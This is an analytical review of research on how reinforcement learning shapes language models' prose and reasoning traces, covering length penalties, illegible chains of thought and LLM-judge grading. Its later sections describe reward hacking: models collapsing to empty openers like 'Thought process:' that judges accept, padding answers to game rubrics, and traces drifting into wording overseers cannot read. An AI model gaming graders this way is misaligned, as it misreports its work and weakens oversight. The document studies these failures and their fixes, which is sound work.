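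The three Olmo models give a rough view of how the effect develops over training. Translation changed the measures of rare wording little in the base model's essays and more in the Instruct model's. The change for the Think model, which writes a reasoning trace before answering, was about as large as for the frontier models. The three models differ in several stages of training and received different instructions, so the rise can't be attributed specifically to RLVR. The base model received only the assignment and the word "Essay:", and a software mismatch gave Think its own built-in instructions instead of the ones Instruct received.

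### Translation, genre and readers

Round-trip translation may remove unusual wording from any text, including good human prose. Clark and colleagues cite research in which machine translation favoured common forms and removed signs of who wrote the text. The natural control would be to translate human text the same way and check how much it changes, but the paper doesn't describe doing this.

The Llama models and the Olmo base model are a partial substitute. Their text changed little on the measures of rare wording, so the translator doesn't remove rare wording from all text at the same rate. But these models may just write plainer sentences, which would give the translator less to remove.

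Some of the difference in the use of "that" may reflect the translation system's habits, because Japanese relative clauses have no word corresponding to "that" and the system had to either add one or leave it out when translating back into English. The comparison with human text is better evidence, and it shows a difference in the same direction for most models in conversation. The researchers also repeated the round trip through Russian and with a second translation system, but they compare only word counts across these versions.

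The human comparisons are also flawed, mostly because the genres differ. Film characters speak in short lines and rarely give practical explanations. A person explaining well whether to rent or buy a home would probably use more noun stacks than a film script does. StackExchange is closer to the coding sessions, but its users usually explain a general problem rather than report changes they have just made to the reader's code.

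Essays are the best match, since the models and the students had the same assignments and the researchers kept only essays that scored 5 or 6 out of 6. But nobody asked the models to write like school pupils, who have smaller vocabularies than most adult writers, and this could give the models more rare word pairs. The models had more rare pairs even though the researchers left the students' spelling errors uncorrected, which should raise the students' count because a misspelt word is unlikely to form a pair that occurs in Wikipedia, the reference collection for essays.

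These school essays are the only human comparison for rare wording, noun-verbs and inanimate subjects, so the finding that all nine models exceed human writers on rare wording and inanimate subjects is based only on them. In chat and coding, the researchers used the human collections as the reference for rare wording and didn't score them for noun-verbs or inanimate subjects.

Clark and colleagues did not time readers, ask comprehension questions or collect ratings in either experiment. They rely on earlier studies in which the individual features slowed people down, and some of the features may slow readers very little in ordinary use. Of the six object relatives they print as examples, four have a pronoun as subject, as in "the job you hate", and few readers will stumble over those. Some of their noun-verbs, such as "mirrors" and "masking", are in standard dictionaries. The paper shows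 that models favour certain constructions, but it doesn't show how much longer people spend on a reply or how much they misunderstand.

The nine models are also not fully independent cases, since seven come from two companies and developers may train open models on the outputs of closed ones. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the laboratory behind a text, and the models usually mistook the open model Kimi K3 for Claude. The older Kimi K2.5, which Clark and colleagues tested, seems more distinct, since Claude Fable 5.2 traced 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts to the right laboratory.

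### From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5

The clearest change from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 is a fall in density. Opus 5.5 scored lower in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in each of three settings), and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. The comparisons aren't independent, because the two measures of rare wording should rise and fall together. With only ten chats and five coding sessions per model, many of the individual differences are also uncertain. But the direction is consistent, and both models had the same prompts.

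Two other groups measured related changes on much larger samples. Arena, a website where people compare models' replies, analysed text from August and September 2026, and IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026) reports its figures. *AI Tells* (2026), by the digital marketing agency Graphite, compared articles by models with human ones on matched topics, of which there were 9,974 according to Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026). Graphite measured how far each model's overall use of words differed from that of the human articles, with 0 meaning no difference. It also had Claude Opus 5 score each article from 0 to 100 for mannered prose, meaning metaphors and flourishes used in place of a direct statement. Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* reports those scores.

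| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Human articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence (Arena) | 12.14 words | 10.03 words | – |
| Average reply (Arena) | 453 words | 481 words | – |
| Difference in word use (Graphite) | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0 |
| Mannered prose (Graphite) | 16.75 | 10.57 | 6.65 |

Going by these averages, replies grew from about 37 sentences to about 48. A model that spelled out more and compressed less would probably write longer replies with shorter sentences. But sentence length is only indirect evidence, since a short sentence can still be dense. Clark and colleagues' measures are more informative, especially dependency length, which they adjusted for sentence length.

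The Physics arXiv Blog's *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (2026) takes the Opus result as a sign that readability is a training choice. According to Menow's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins "comme une IA"*, Anthropic worked on the clarity of the new model's writing. So a developer can probably reduce these features if it tries. The comparison is much less useful for explaining why Opus 5 had so many of them, since the two models may differ in data, human feedback, length penalties and much else.

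Not all measures of human-like prose agree. Clubic reports that word use in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differed more from the human articles than word use in GPT-5.6 Sol did (0.109 against 0.101). Yet Astra scored only 1.2 times the human average for mannered prose, while Opus 5.5 scored 1.6 times.

### Training with a charge for every token

Clark and colleagues' second experiment controls the cause directly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn structured records of events into sentences. For a record in which "he" mails "a book" to "the kids", the model could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". A program checked that every phrase was there in the right role, and accepted both versions. The reward was

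$$R = c\,f - \lambda\,|y|$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct sentence and 0 otherwise, $f$ is 1 for a valid format and 0 otherwise, $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ is the charge per token. The researchers tried charges of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. They ran each one with and without a KL penalty, using three random seeds, for 24 runs in all. At 0.01 per token, and counting a word as a token, the plain sentences about the school trip would lose 0.24 more than the dense one.

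The experiment used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$. That division would have magnified these small penalties, so the experiment applied much less pressure than ordinary GRPO would have.

Without a KL penalty, every run with a length penalty, even the smallest, ended with a near-total preference for the short forms. In the two trained constructions with an optional "that", the model omitted it more than 98% of the time. With a KL penalty, the preference rose more gradually as the length penalty grew. The researchers then tested constructions that hadn't appeared in training by measuring which of two sentences the model assigned a higher probability.

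| Pair of wordings | Tokens saved | In training? | Move toward the short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave Ana the keys / gave the keys to Ana | 1 | Yes | Near-total without a KL penalty |
| the cake (that) Sam baked | 1 | Yes | Over 98% without a KL penalty |
| knew (that) it was late | 1 | Yes | Over 98% without a KL penalty |
| so (that) we could hear; sure (that) it was shut | 1 | No | Yes |
| the old car's door / the door of the old car | 1 | No | Only without a KL penalty |
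| a stone hit it / it was hit by a stone | Usually 2 | No | None |
| (in order) to catch the bus | 2 | No | None |
| all (of) the plates | 1 | No | Already near the maximum |

The tendency to drop "that" spread readily to new constructions, but there is much less evidence that the model learned a general preference for shorter wording. Of the four less closely related pairs, only the possessive one shifted toward the shorter form. The "all of" pair had almost no room to shift, so a fairer count is one out of three. The shorter forms in the other two pairs would have saved more tokens than the shorter possessive, which suggests that the model learned particular grammatical habits rather than a rule to save tokens wherever possible.

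Clark and colleagues also derive what the KL penalty should do once training has fully settled. Take a short form and a long form that are equally correct, and let the odds be the probability of the short form divided by that of the long one. If the short form saves $\Delta$ tokens, then

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The odds rise by the same factor in every context. To connect this to uniform information density, suppose the original model omits "that" 10% of the time where readers need it and 80% of the time where they don't. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the value in the experiment, and a saving of one token, the formula gives:

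| Charge per token | "that" omitted where needed | "that" omitted where not needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 84% |
| 0.03 | 19% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 98% |

With a small length penalty, the model still writes "that" mostly where it helps. When the penalty is 0.1, the model omits more than half of the useful instances. Without a KL penalty, the odds of omission keep rising for as long as training continues. The model would then stop distinguishing between places where "that" helps and places where it doesn't, which fits the near-total preferences in the experiment.

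### A length penalty is not a verifiable reward

Clark and colleagues suspect that verifiable rewards are partly responsible for dense prose, but in this experiment they varied the length penalty. A program checked correctness in every run, so only the runs without a length penalty test a verifiable reward by itself. Without a KL penalty, those runs ended with anywhere from 0% to 100% short forms, depending on the seed. The correctness check did not favor either form, and the length penalty determined which one the model used. This supports the narrower claim that a verifiable reward does not protect words that help the reader, so training can remove them if developers add a length penalty.

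They also argue by elimination that compression is more likely to come from RLVR, because RLHF tends to reward longer answers. But R1-Zero's responses grew about eightfold under RLVR, so a length penalty or a length limit is a more likely cause.

Developers use length penalties. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, calls them a primary way of making reasoning more efficient with reinforcement learning. Their designs vary a lot, and many are gentler than a fixed penalty per token. Some are more lenient on long responses so that the model can still reason at length about hard problems. *Magistral* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the French company Mistral. The model's training deducts nothing until a response approaches the maximum length, after which the deduction rises linearly to 0.1.

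Suppose the maximum length is 10,000 tokens and the deduction starts at 8,000. Dropping a "that" from a 7,000-token response doesn't change the reward, because no deduction applies. At 9,000 tokens, dropping one raises the reward by 0.00005. The penalties in Clark and colleagues' experiment were 200 to 2,000 times as large. There may still be some pressure to shorten the final answer, because dividing by $\sigma$ could magnify a small deduction, and a long reasoning trace can bring even a short answer into the range where the deduction applies.

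The small model also had unusually little to cut. It had to use every phrase exactly as given and add nothing else, so almost the only way to save a token was to change the grammar. A model writing a full reply can cut repetition and filler first. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a length penalty seems to have removed mostly that kind of text. Without the penalty, answers on general-domain data grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length, and its authors suspect the model was exploiting a reward that favoured long responses. With the penalty, answers were shorter and the reasoning grew. They measured only length, so their results don't show whether the penalty also removed words that readers needed.

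The second experiment also tests only one of the six features that the first one describes, the object relative without "that". It gives no direct evidence that a length penalty produces noun stacks or figurative phrases such as deadlines that "ambush" people. Some of these phrases don't even save words. "The whole conversation is eating its own tail", a line from one of the chats, is longer than "We keep going round in circles".

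A better test would be to train one model twice on the same problems, once with a length penalty and once without, saving checkpoints and measuring all six features in its answers to ordinary questions. If the features became more common even without the penalty, the correctness reward would be a much more likely cause. Clark and colleagues say that following frontier models through training isn't feasible at scale, but it should be possible with a small open model, and readers could then compare its answers from before and after training.

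## How readable the reasoning trace remains

Clark and colleagues measured the text that models write for users, which developers usually train to be helpful as well as correct. Reasoning traces get much less of that training. Neither a correctness check nor R1's helpfulness reward scores their wording. DeepSeek did apply a safety reward model to the traces, but only to catch harmful content. The wording can change a great deal without lowering the reward, as long as the model can still work from its own trace.

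A KL penalty should limit this drift, but R1-Zero's was weak. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, its weight was 0.001, a fortieth of the weight in *DeepSeekMath*. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore measured only the drift since the last replacement, so the model could move far from its original style in small stages.

### R1-Zero's mixed languages

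R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, and some of them switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek's explanation is that the base model had learned from text in many languages, especially those two. An invented example shows the effect:

> Let n be the number of boxes. 因为 each box holds 6, 所以 n = 42/6 = 7.

The Chinese words mean "because" and "so". Someone who reads only English can't follow the logic of the sentence, but the checker evaluates only the 7.

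DeepSeek began R1's training with a set of readable examples. It collected thousands of problems, sampled several R1-Zero traces for each, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote traces in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more of them similarly, and people checked the results. The examples also gave R1 a more personal voice. It tends to write "I", whereas R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek says it did this mainly to improve the product for users, and warns that the human-sounding voice may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

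DeepSeek then added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

For an English question, a 200-word trace with 20 Chinese words scores 0.9, and one entirely in English scores 1. When all the answers in a group are correct, GRPO magnifies this small difference, as it does with a small length penalty. But the measure only counts words, so a jumble of English words would also score 1.

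DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the readable examples. Without the reward, the model's language became less consistent as training went on. With it, consistency held steady, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. In this one small model, readable examples alone did not prevent language mixing. The lower coding scores might mean that switching languages helps a little, or that the extra reward competes with the reward for correctness.

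Even after R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which used both measures, DeepSeek found some of the output "chaotic and difficult to read". It removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, then used the rest in the next round of imitation training.

### Illegible traces in 14 models

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, looked for a broader problem that included nonsensical phrases and random words. He gave 14 models graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3, and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1.

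GPT-4o scored the traces for legibility, with higher scores for less legible text. Text that scored 3 was somewhat condensed, while text above 5 was hard to follow. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote illegible traces, but the Claude models did not. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose thinks reinforcement learning probably caused the illegibility.

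Traces usually began legibly and became harder to read. R1 started one chemistry question in plain English, but later wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". "Benz Sibelius" probably means benzyne, a molecule in the problem. Further on, most of the words had no visible connection to chemistry. Traces were also less legible on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for length.

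To find out whether QwQ needed the illegible text, he cut each trace at the point where its score first reached 6 and made the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. This is probably a relative fall, because he also reports a 36% increase in wrong answers, and a drop in accuracy from about 68% to 32% would fit both figures.

QwQ evidently needed something in the missing text. But cutting a trace removes all the working after that point, and cutting a readable trace halfway would also reduce accuracy. Jose got similar results when he scored the text in much smaller chunks, so the drop in accuracy probably wasn't caused by large chunks discarding readable text along with the nonsense. A better control would be to cut readable traces at similar points and compare the losses.

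He also sampled 100 responses from QwQ to each question and checked whether the more legible ones were right more often. The correlation was positive on some questions and negative on others, with an average of 0.061. If illegible text were a better way to reason, the illegible responses should have been right more often. GRPO also compares responses to the same question, so with so little correlation, a correctness reward would barely push the model toward or away from legible text, although the correlation may have been different earlier in QwQ's training.

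The R1 results are now in doubt. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran Jose's code for R1 again and changed only the company that hosted the model. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace.)

| R1 on the same questions | Jose's host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| Least legible traces | 29.4% scored above 7 | None scored above 5 |

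Accuracy was also much higher with the new host. Both hosts appear to have run the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference, but a fault in the first host's software might. Every token depends on the ones before it, so small errors could build up over a long trace. That would fit the way traces got worse as they went on, but it fits less well with R1's coherent final answers. The re-run covered only R1, so the QwQ results may still hold.

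How much DeepSeek's corrections seem to have helped also depends on which of these scores is right. Jose's average for R1-Zero was 4.59, so if R1's true score was 4.30, the readable examples and the language reward barely helped. If it was 2.30, they may have helped a lot, unless R1-Zero's score has the same problem.

### Compression, leftovers and shorthand

An illegible passage could be compressed reasoning that carries more information per token than ordinary English. Jose considers this unlikely, because QwQ's illegible attempts were no more accurate than its legible ones. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a deliberate attempt to produce such compression. In this project, from the fall 2025 round of the research mentoring programme SPAR, researchers used GRPO to train small models that had already learned to imitate R1.

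In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model was asked for responses of about 50 tokens and received less reward the further it was from that length. After about 30,000 problems, most of its responses were exactly 50 tokens long and no longer included useful working. One problem asked how many metres A beats B by in a 200-metre race if A finishes in 18 seconds and B finishes 7 seconds later. The model wrote "The result is 14 meters" twice without any calculation, but the right answer is 56. In another run, the target length shrank gradually. Responses fell to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text was still generally legible.

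The researchers found no good examples of reasoning that was compressed and illegible but still effective. Their model skipped intermediate steps, whereas Clark and colleagues' model had little to cut except grammar. A larger model might manage the compression that these small models did not.

Another explanation is that illegible text is left over from training. GRPO raises the probability of every token in a correct answer, including useless ones, so nonsense can survive if it does no harm. The SPAR researchers produced this effect by raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for unpredictable text, accuracy on school arithmetic held steady or rose while strange tokens accumulated. In one response, bits of code and text in several scripts interrupted a calculation about saving for a phone, but the calculation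 was still in plain English, with the steps $800 − $240 = $560 and $560 / $80 = 7 weeks.

Developers are unlikely to train at such a high temperature, and the nonsense spread to the final answers too. So the experiment is a poor model of any commercial system, but it shows that a correctness reward can leave a lot of useless text in place.

Jose leans toward a version of this explanation in which the odd tokens contain no reasoning but still cue the next step. This would fit the results of both his QwQ tests, because the model would do worse without its usual cues, and illegible traces would be no more accurate than legible ones.

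A passage may also be meaningful shorthand that outsiders haven't learned. "Pt SOB, hx CHF" looks like noise until someone explains that the patient is short of breath and has a history of heart failure. OpenAI's o3 used "watchers" in its traces to mean human overseers, and readers who know this can understand the word. A glossary seems less likely to help with another o3 passage, "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

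Researchers disagree about how much of the problem lies with the reader. Some think that unless developers prevent it, words will drift in meaning whenever the reward covers only outcomes, much as private notes become cryptic. They point out that o3 uses odd words too often for them to be chance slips. On science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

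Others have read many traces from DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini and other model families and found them close to ordinary English. They regard o3 as an exception and find even R1-Zero much easier to follow. They also report that models seem confused by o3's odd words when they appear in a prompt. This is evidence against the words having a hidden meaning, but it isn't decisive, because a model may treat words differently in its own trace.

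Developers rarely disclose how they trained the traces, so it is hard to tell whether a readable trace stayed readable through RLVR or was trained to be readable. The Claude models don't isolate the effect of RLVR, because Anthropic accidentally let graders see some traces while training several recent ones. Training on traces can also make them less readable. The most extreme repetition in o3's traces seems to come mostly from later safety training, in which the model imitated example traces, although some words had already changed meaning before then. There is fairly strong evidence that o3's vocabulary drifted, but much less that this happens by default.

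### Whether weaker models can follow a trace

A judge's score measures whether a trace looks readable, but not whether a reader can use it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested usability directly by giving two small models the start of a trace and having them try to finish the problem. The study collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, science questions and law-school logic puzzles.

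Their main measure, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all the starting portions. Suppose a small model gets the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then 100% of a trace. If it answers correctly from 40% onward, the trace scores 0.8. If it needs the whole trace, the score is 0.2. A high score means the early part of the trace contains enough of the working for a weaker model to finish the problem.

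Roytburg and colleagues report that more accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The table shows seven of the 12 models.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
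| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The pattern is weaker than it appears from the headline result. The correlation between the overall rankings of the 12 models is only about −0.17, and it becomes about +0.27 when GPT-OSS-120B and its smaller version are excluded. Much of the effect therefore comes from two accurate models from one developer. Length has a clearer link with usefulness, as longer traces were generally more useful to the small models (a correlation of 0.68).

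R1 and QwQ, which did badly in Jose's study, rank third and fourth in the study by Roytburg and colleagues. The results are compatible because a trace can contain both nonsense and clear working. The Roytburg study also used only problems that all the large models had solved, and Jose found traces more legible on easier questions.

They then asked small models to judge whether traces were correct. On mathematics, when a small model judged a trace to be wrong, that judgment was much more likely to be right if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. On science questions, they found no such link after adjusting for length, probably because the small models didn't know enough science. The reward models they tested barely rewarded transfer utility, so training against them probably wouldn't encourage it.

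The study had no human readers and did not compare the same model before and after RLVR, so it doesn't show how hard people find the traces to read or how RLVR affected them.

### Whether the trace matters to the answer

A trace can be easy to read and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether the answer depends on the trace by cutting the trace short after every token. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives its final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

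$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the gap between two probabilities and is 0 when they are equal. If the answer has a probability of 90% throughout the trace, the score is 0. If the probability stays at 10% for three quarters of the trace and then jumps to 90%, the score is about 0.40, using base-2 logarithms.

Their other measure, sufficiency, tests whether an outsider could get the answer from the trace. They removed the answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the original question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, since a trace can pass even if important steps are missing.

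Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle tasks with automatic checks. The causal importance of the reasoning traces fell on 19 tasks, and their sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a task about rotating and cropping grids of numbers, accuracy could improve even as the traces shrank to vague plans, but on a geometry task the traces gained concrete calculations.

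Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need a trace for many of these tasks, so they also trained it to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, models with a trace were on average 5 points less accurate than models without one. Where either measure was high, models with a trace were 18 points more accurate. So the trace tended to lose its content where the model could manage without it. Difficult mathematics may need more working, so the result may not apply there.

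The starting point mattered too. Tasks that began with high scores tended to end with them, especially for sufficiency. For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate a few clear explanations from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and then applied RLVR. These are the approximate averages at the end:

| Explanations imitated | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
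|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Final accuracy was about 30% without the explanations and roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the traces, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. This fits Jose's expectation that reasoning can be legible without losing much performance.

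### Readable answers after illegible traces

In Jose's study, even the models with the least legible traces returned to coherent text for the final answer, so an illegible trace is poor evidence that the answer will be illegible. Subtler habits could still carry over from the trace to the answer. Jose looked for text that had stopped making sense, and an answer full of stacked nouns and missing "that"s can be coherent but tiring to read.

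## Writing shaped by automated graders

A program can check whether a sum comes to 77 but not whether an explanation of a medical symptom is sound, so developers often use a language model to grade final answers that a program can't. This grader usually reads the whole answer, so wording can affect the score even if the developers only meant to reward the content.

Suppose that during training a model starts to open every answer with "Final answer:". There are four possible reasons:

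| What is happening | How the phrase comes to be used |
|---|---|
| Meeting a required format | The checker reads only the text after the phrase |
| Scoring without a correct answer | The judge accepts the phrase even when no answer follows it |
| Writing in a manner the judge overrates | The judge gives a mediocre answer extra credit because it looks organised |
| Reasoning about the grader | The model writes in its trace that the grader probably wants the phrase, then uses it |

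Only reasoning about the grader shows that the model has some internal notion of what scores its work. Without such reasoning, selection is enough to explain the habit, because answers that happened to contain the phrase scored higher. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can reliably earn high rewards without any concept of reward. They add that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, so a reasoning trace that never mentions a grader doesn't rule out such beliefs.

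### Answer checkers and unit tests

Prose has no effect on unit test results. It affects an answer checker's result only through the box around the answer and the notation. The increase in boxed answers that Lyu measured is a clear case of models meeting a required format.

Developers also train models to follow writing instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas" or "write three paragraphs". These checks don't measure whether the text reads well. The sentence "We packed the tent the stove and the maps" passes the comma check, though a reader will stumble over it. Tu and colleagues cite evidence that models overfit to a small set of these constraints. They also cite IFBench, a benchmark of 58 unfamiliar constraints, whose creators found that RLVR helped models follow new ones. Training on such checks can therefore teach a general skill.

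Grading programs are too literal for many tasks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on VerifyBench, a test of graders, a program called math-verify was right 67% of the time and GPT-4o 94%. This is a good reason to replace the program with a model, but the model can make mistakes that the program would not.

### Judges that compare an answer with a reference

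In this kind of training, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the trained model's response. It replies YES or NO, and the reward is 1 or 0. Zhao and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The training collapsed, and responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained model's responses consisted only of "Thought Process:" and another 3% only of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct.

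To see how common the problem was, they gave ten empty responses to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The responses included English openings, punctuation marks, a blank space and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table shows how often five judges accepted some of these responses on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The last column shows the repaired judge's results.

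| Entire response | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Repaired 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 89.0% | 35.9% | 17.2% | 14.8% | 0% |
| : | 90.8% | 24.4% | 16.9% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Thought process: | 90.9% | 21.1% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Let's solve this problem step by step. | 90.8% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Solution | 90.5% | 40.1% | 29.3% | 5.9% | 0% |

The rates depend heavily on the questions. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 58% of the harder MATH problems. Across all ten responses and five sets, the average was 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for o1.

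Selection could cause the collapse. If a model's honest attempts are right 40% of the time and the judge accepts "Thought process:" 70% of the time, the empty opening earns more on average. Sampling can produce this response without any planning, because ordinary solutions often begin with such a phrase and a response only has to stop there. The run included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which did not prevent the collapse.

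Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer, ignoring the response. Removing the question from the judge's prompt supported this, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. But on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is probably incomplete. Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five attempts wasn't a reliable fix, since it raised the overall rate for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B judge from 12.6% to 40.4%.

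To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded responses from earlier work. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically just announced the task, and labelled it NO. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples. The repaired judge accepted empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so it hadn't simply learned to reject everything.

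Most of the improvement seems to come from the original 160,000 examples. A judge fine-tuned on those alone averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model before fine-tuning. The extra examples helped more with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. These tests used fixed responses, whereas a model in training keeps producing new ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that phrases suggesting reflection or checking at the end of a solution might also fool judges, and they did not target those phrases in their repair.

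A developer will quickly notice a model that answers every question with "Thought process:", but a few phrases that impress the judge would be much harder to spot in a complete answer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which inserting "wait, let me think about it" between two candidate answers made reasoning models favour the second.

### Rubrics that reward coverage

For open-ended questions, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the judge's mark $g_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

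$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose someone asks, "I water my basil every day and the leaves are turning yellow. What should I do?" The rubric gives one point for each of eight topics the answer mentions: overwatering, drainage, light, nitrogen, pests, cold, disease and pot size. Here are a focused answer and an exhaustive one.

> You're probably watering it too often. I'd wait until the top inch of soil is dry before watering again, and check that the pot has a drainage hole.

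> Yellow leaves can result from overwatering, poor drainage, low light, nitrogen deficiency, aphids, cold draughts, downy mildew or a root-bound pot. Adjust watering, improve drainage, increase light, fertilise, inspect the undersides of leaves, relocate the plant, remove affected foliage and repot as needed.

| | Focused answer | Exhaustive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 28 | 43 |
| Topics mentioned | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
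| Score | 0.25 | 1 |
| Uses the fact that the person waters daily | Yes | No |
| Makes clear what to do first | Yes | No |

The exhaustive answer scores four times as high, but the reader has to match eight causes with eight remedies and then guess which pair applies. It is also denser than the focused answer, because most of its words name a cause or a remedy and few explain how these relate to the question.

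The rubric could include a ninth criterion, with weight $w$, for leaving out causes that the question makes unlikely. The focused answer would then score $(2+w)/(8+w)$ and the exhaustive one $8/(8+w)$. The focused answer scores higher only if $w$ is greater than 6, so this one criterion would need more than about 43% of the total weight.

Real rubrics can give far more weight to what an answer includes than to what it leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), 90.2% of the rubric weight was for the presence of something in the answer, such as a statement about blood volume in pregnancy. The model went from meeting 27.6% of these criteria to meeting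 42.5%, but it met fewer of the criteria about what to leave out. Its answers became longer and denser in claims. According to the survey, stock advice to see a doctor could also earn points without any real thought about safety.

Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Mahmoud and colleagues also report declines in factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. All the judges were models, so these results don't show what human readers would prefer. But model judges are known to favour long answers, which makes it harder to attribute their preference for the original model to bias. GRPO's division by length may have contributed to the longer answers, but it wouldn't explain why the gains were concentrated in criteria that an answer could meet by mentioning something.

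This study shows only a correlation between coverage and worse answers. A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same questions, once with a rubric that rewards coverage and once with a rubric that gives much more weight to relevance.

### Mistakes in applying a rubric

A rubric judge can also give an answer credit for content that isn't in it. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three models rejected.

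| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
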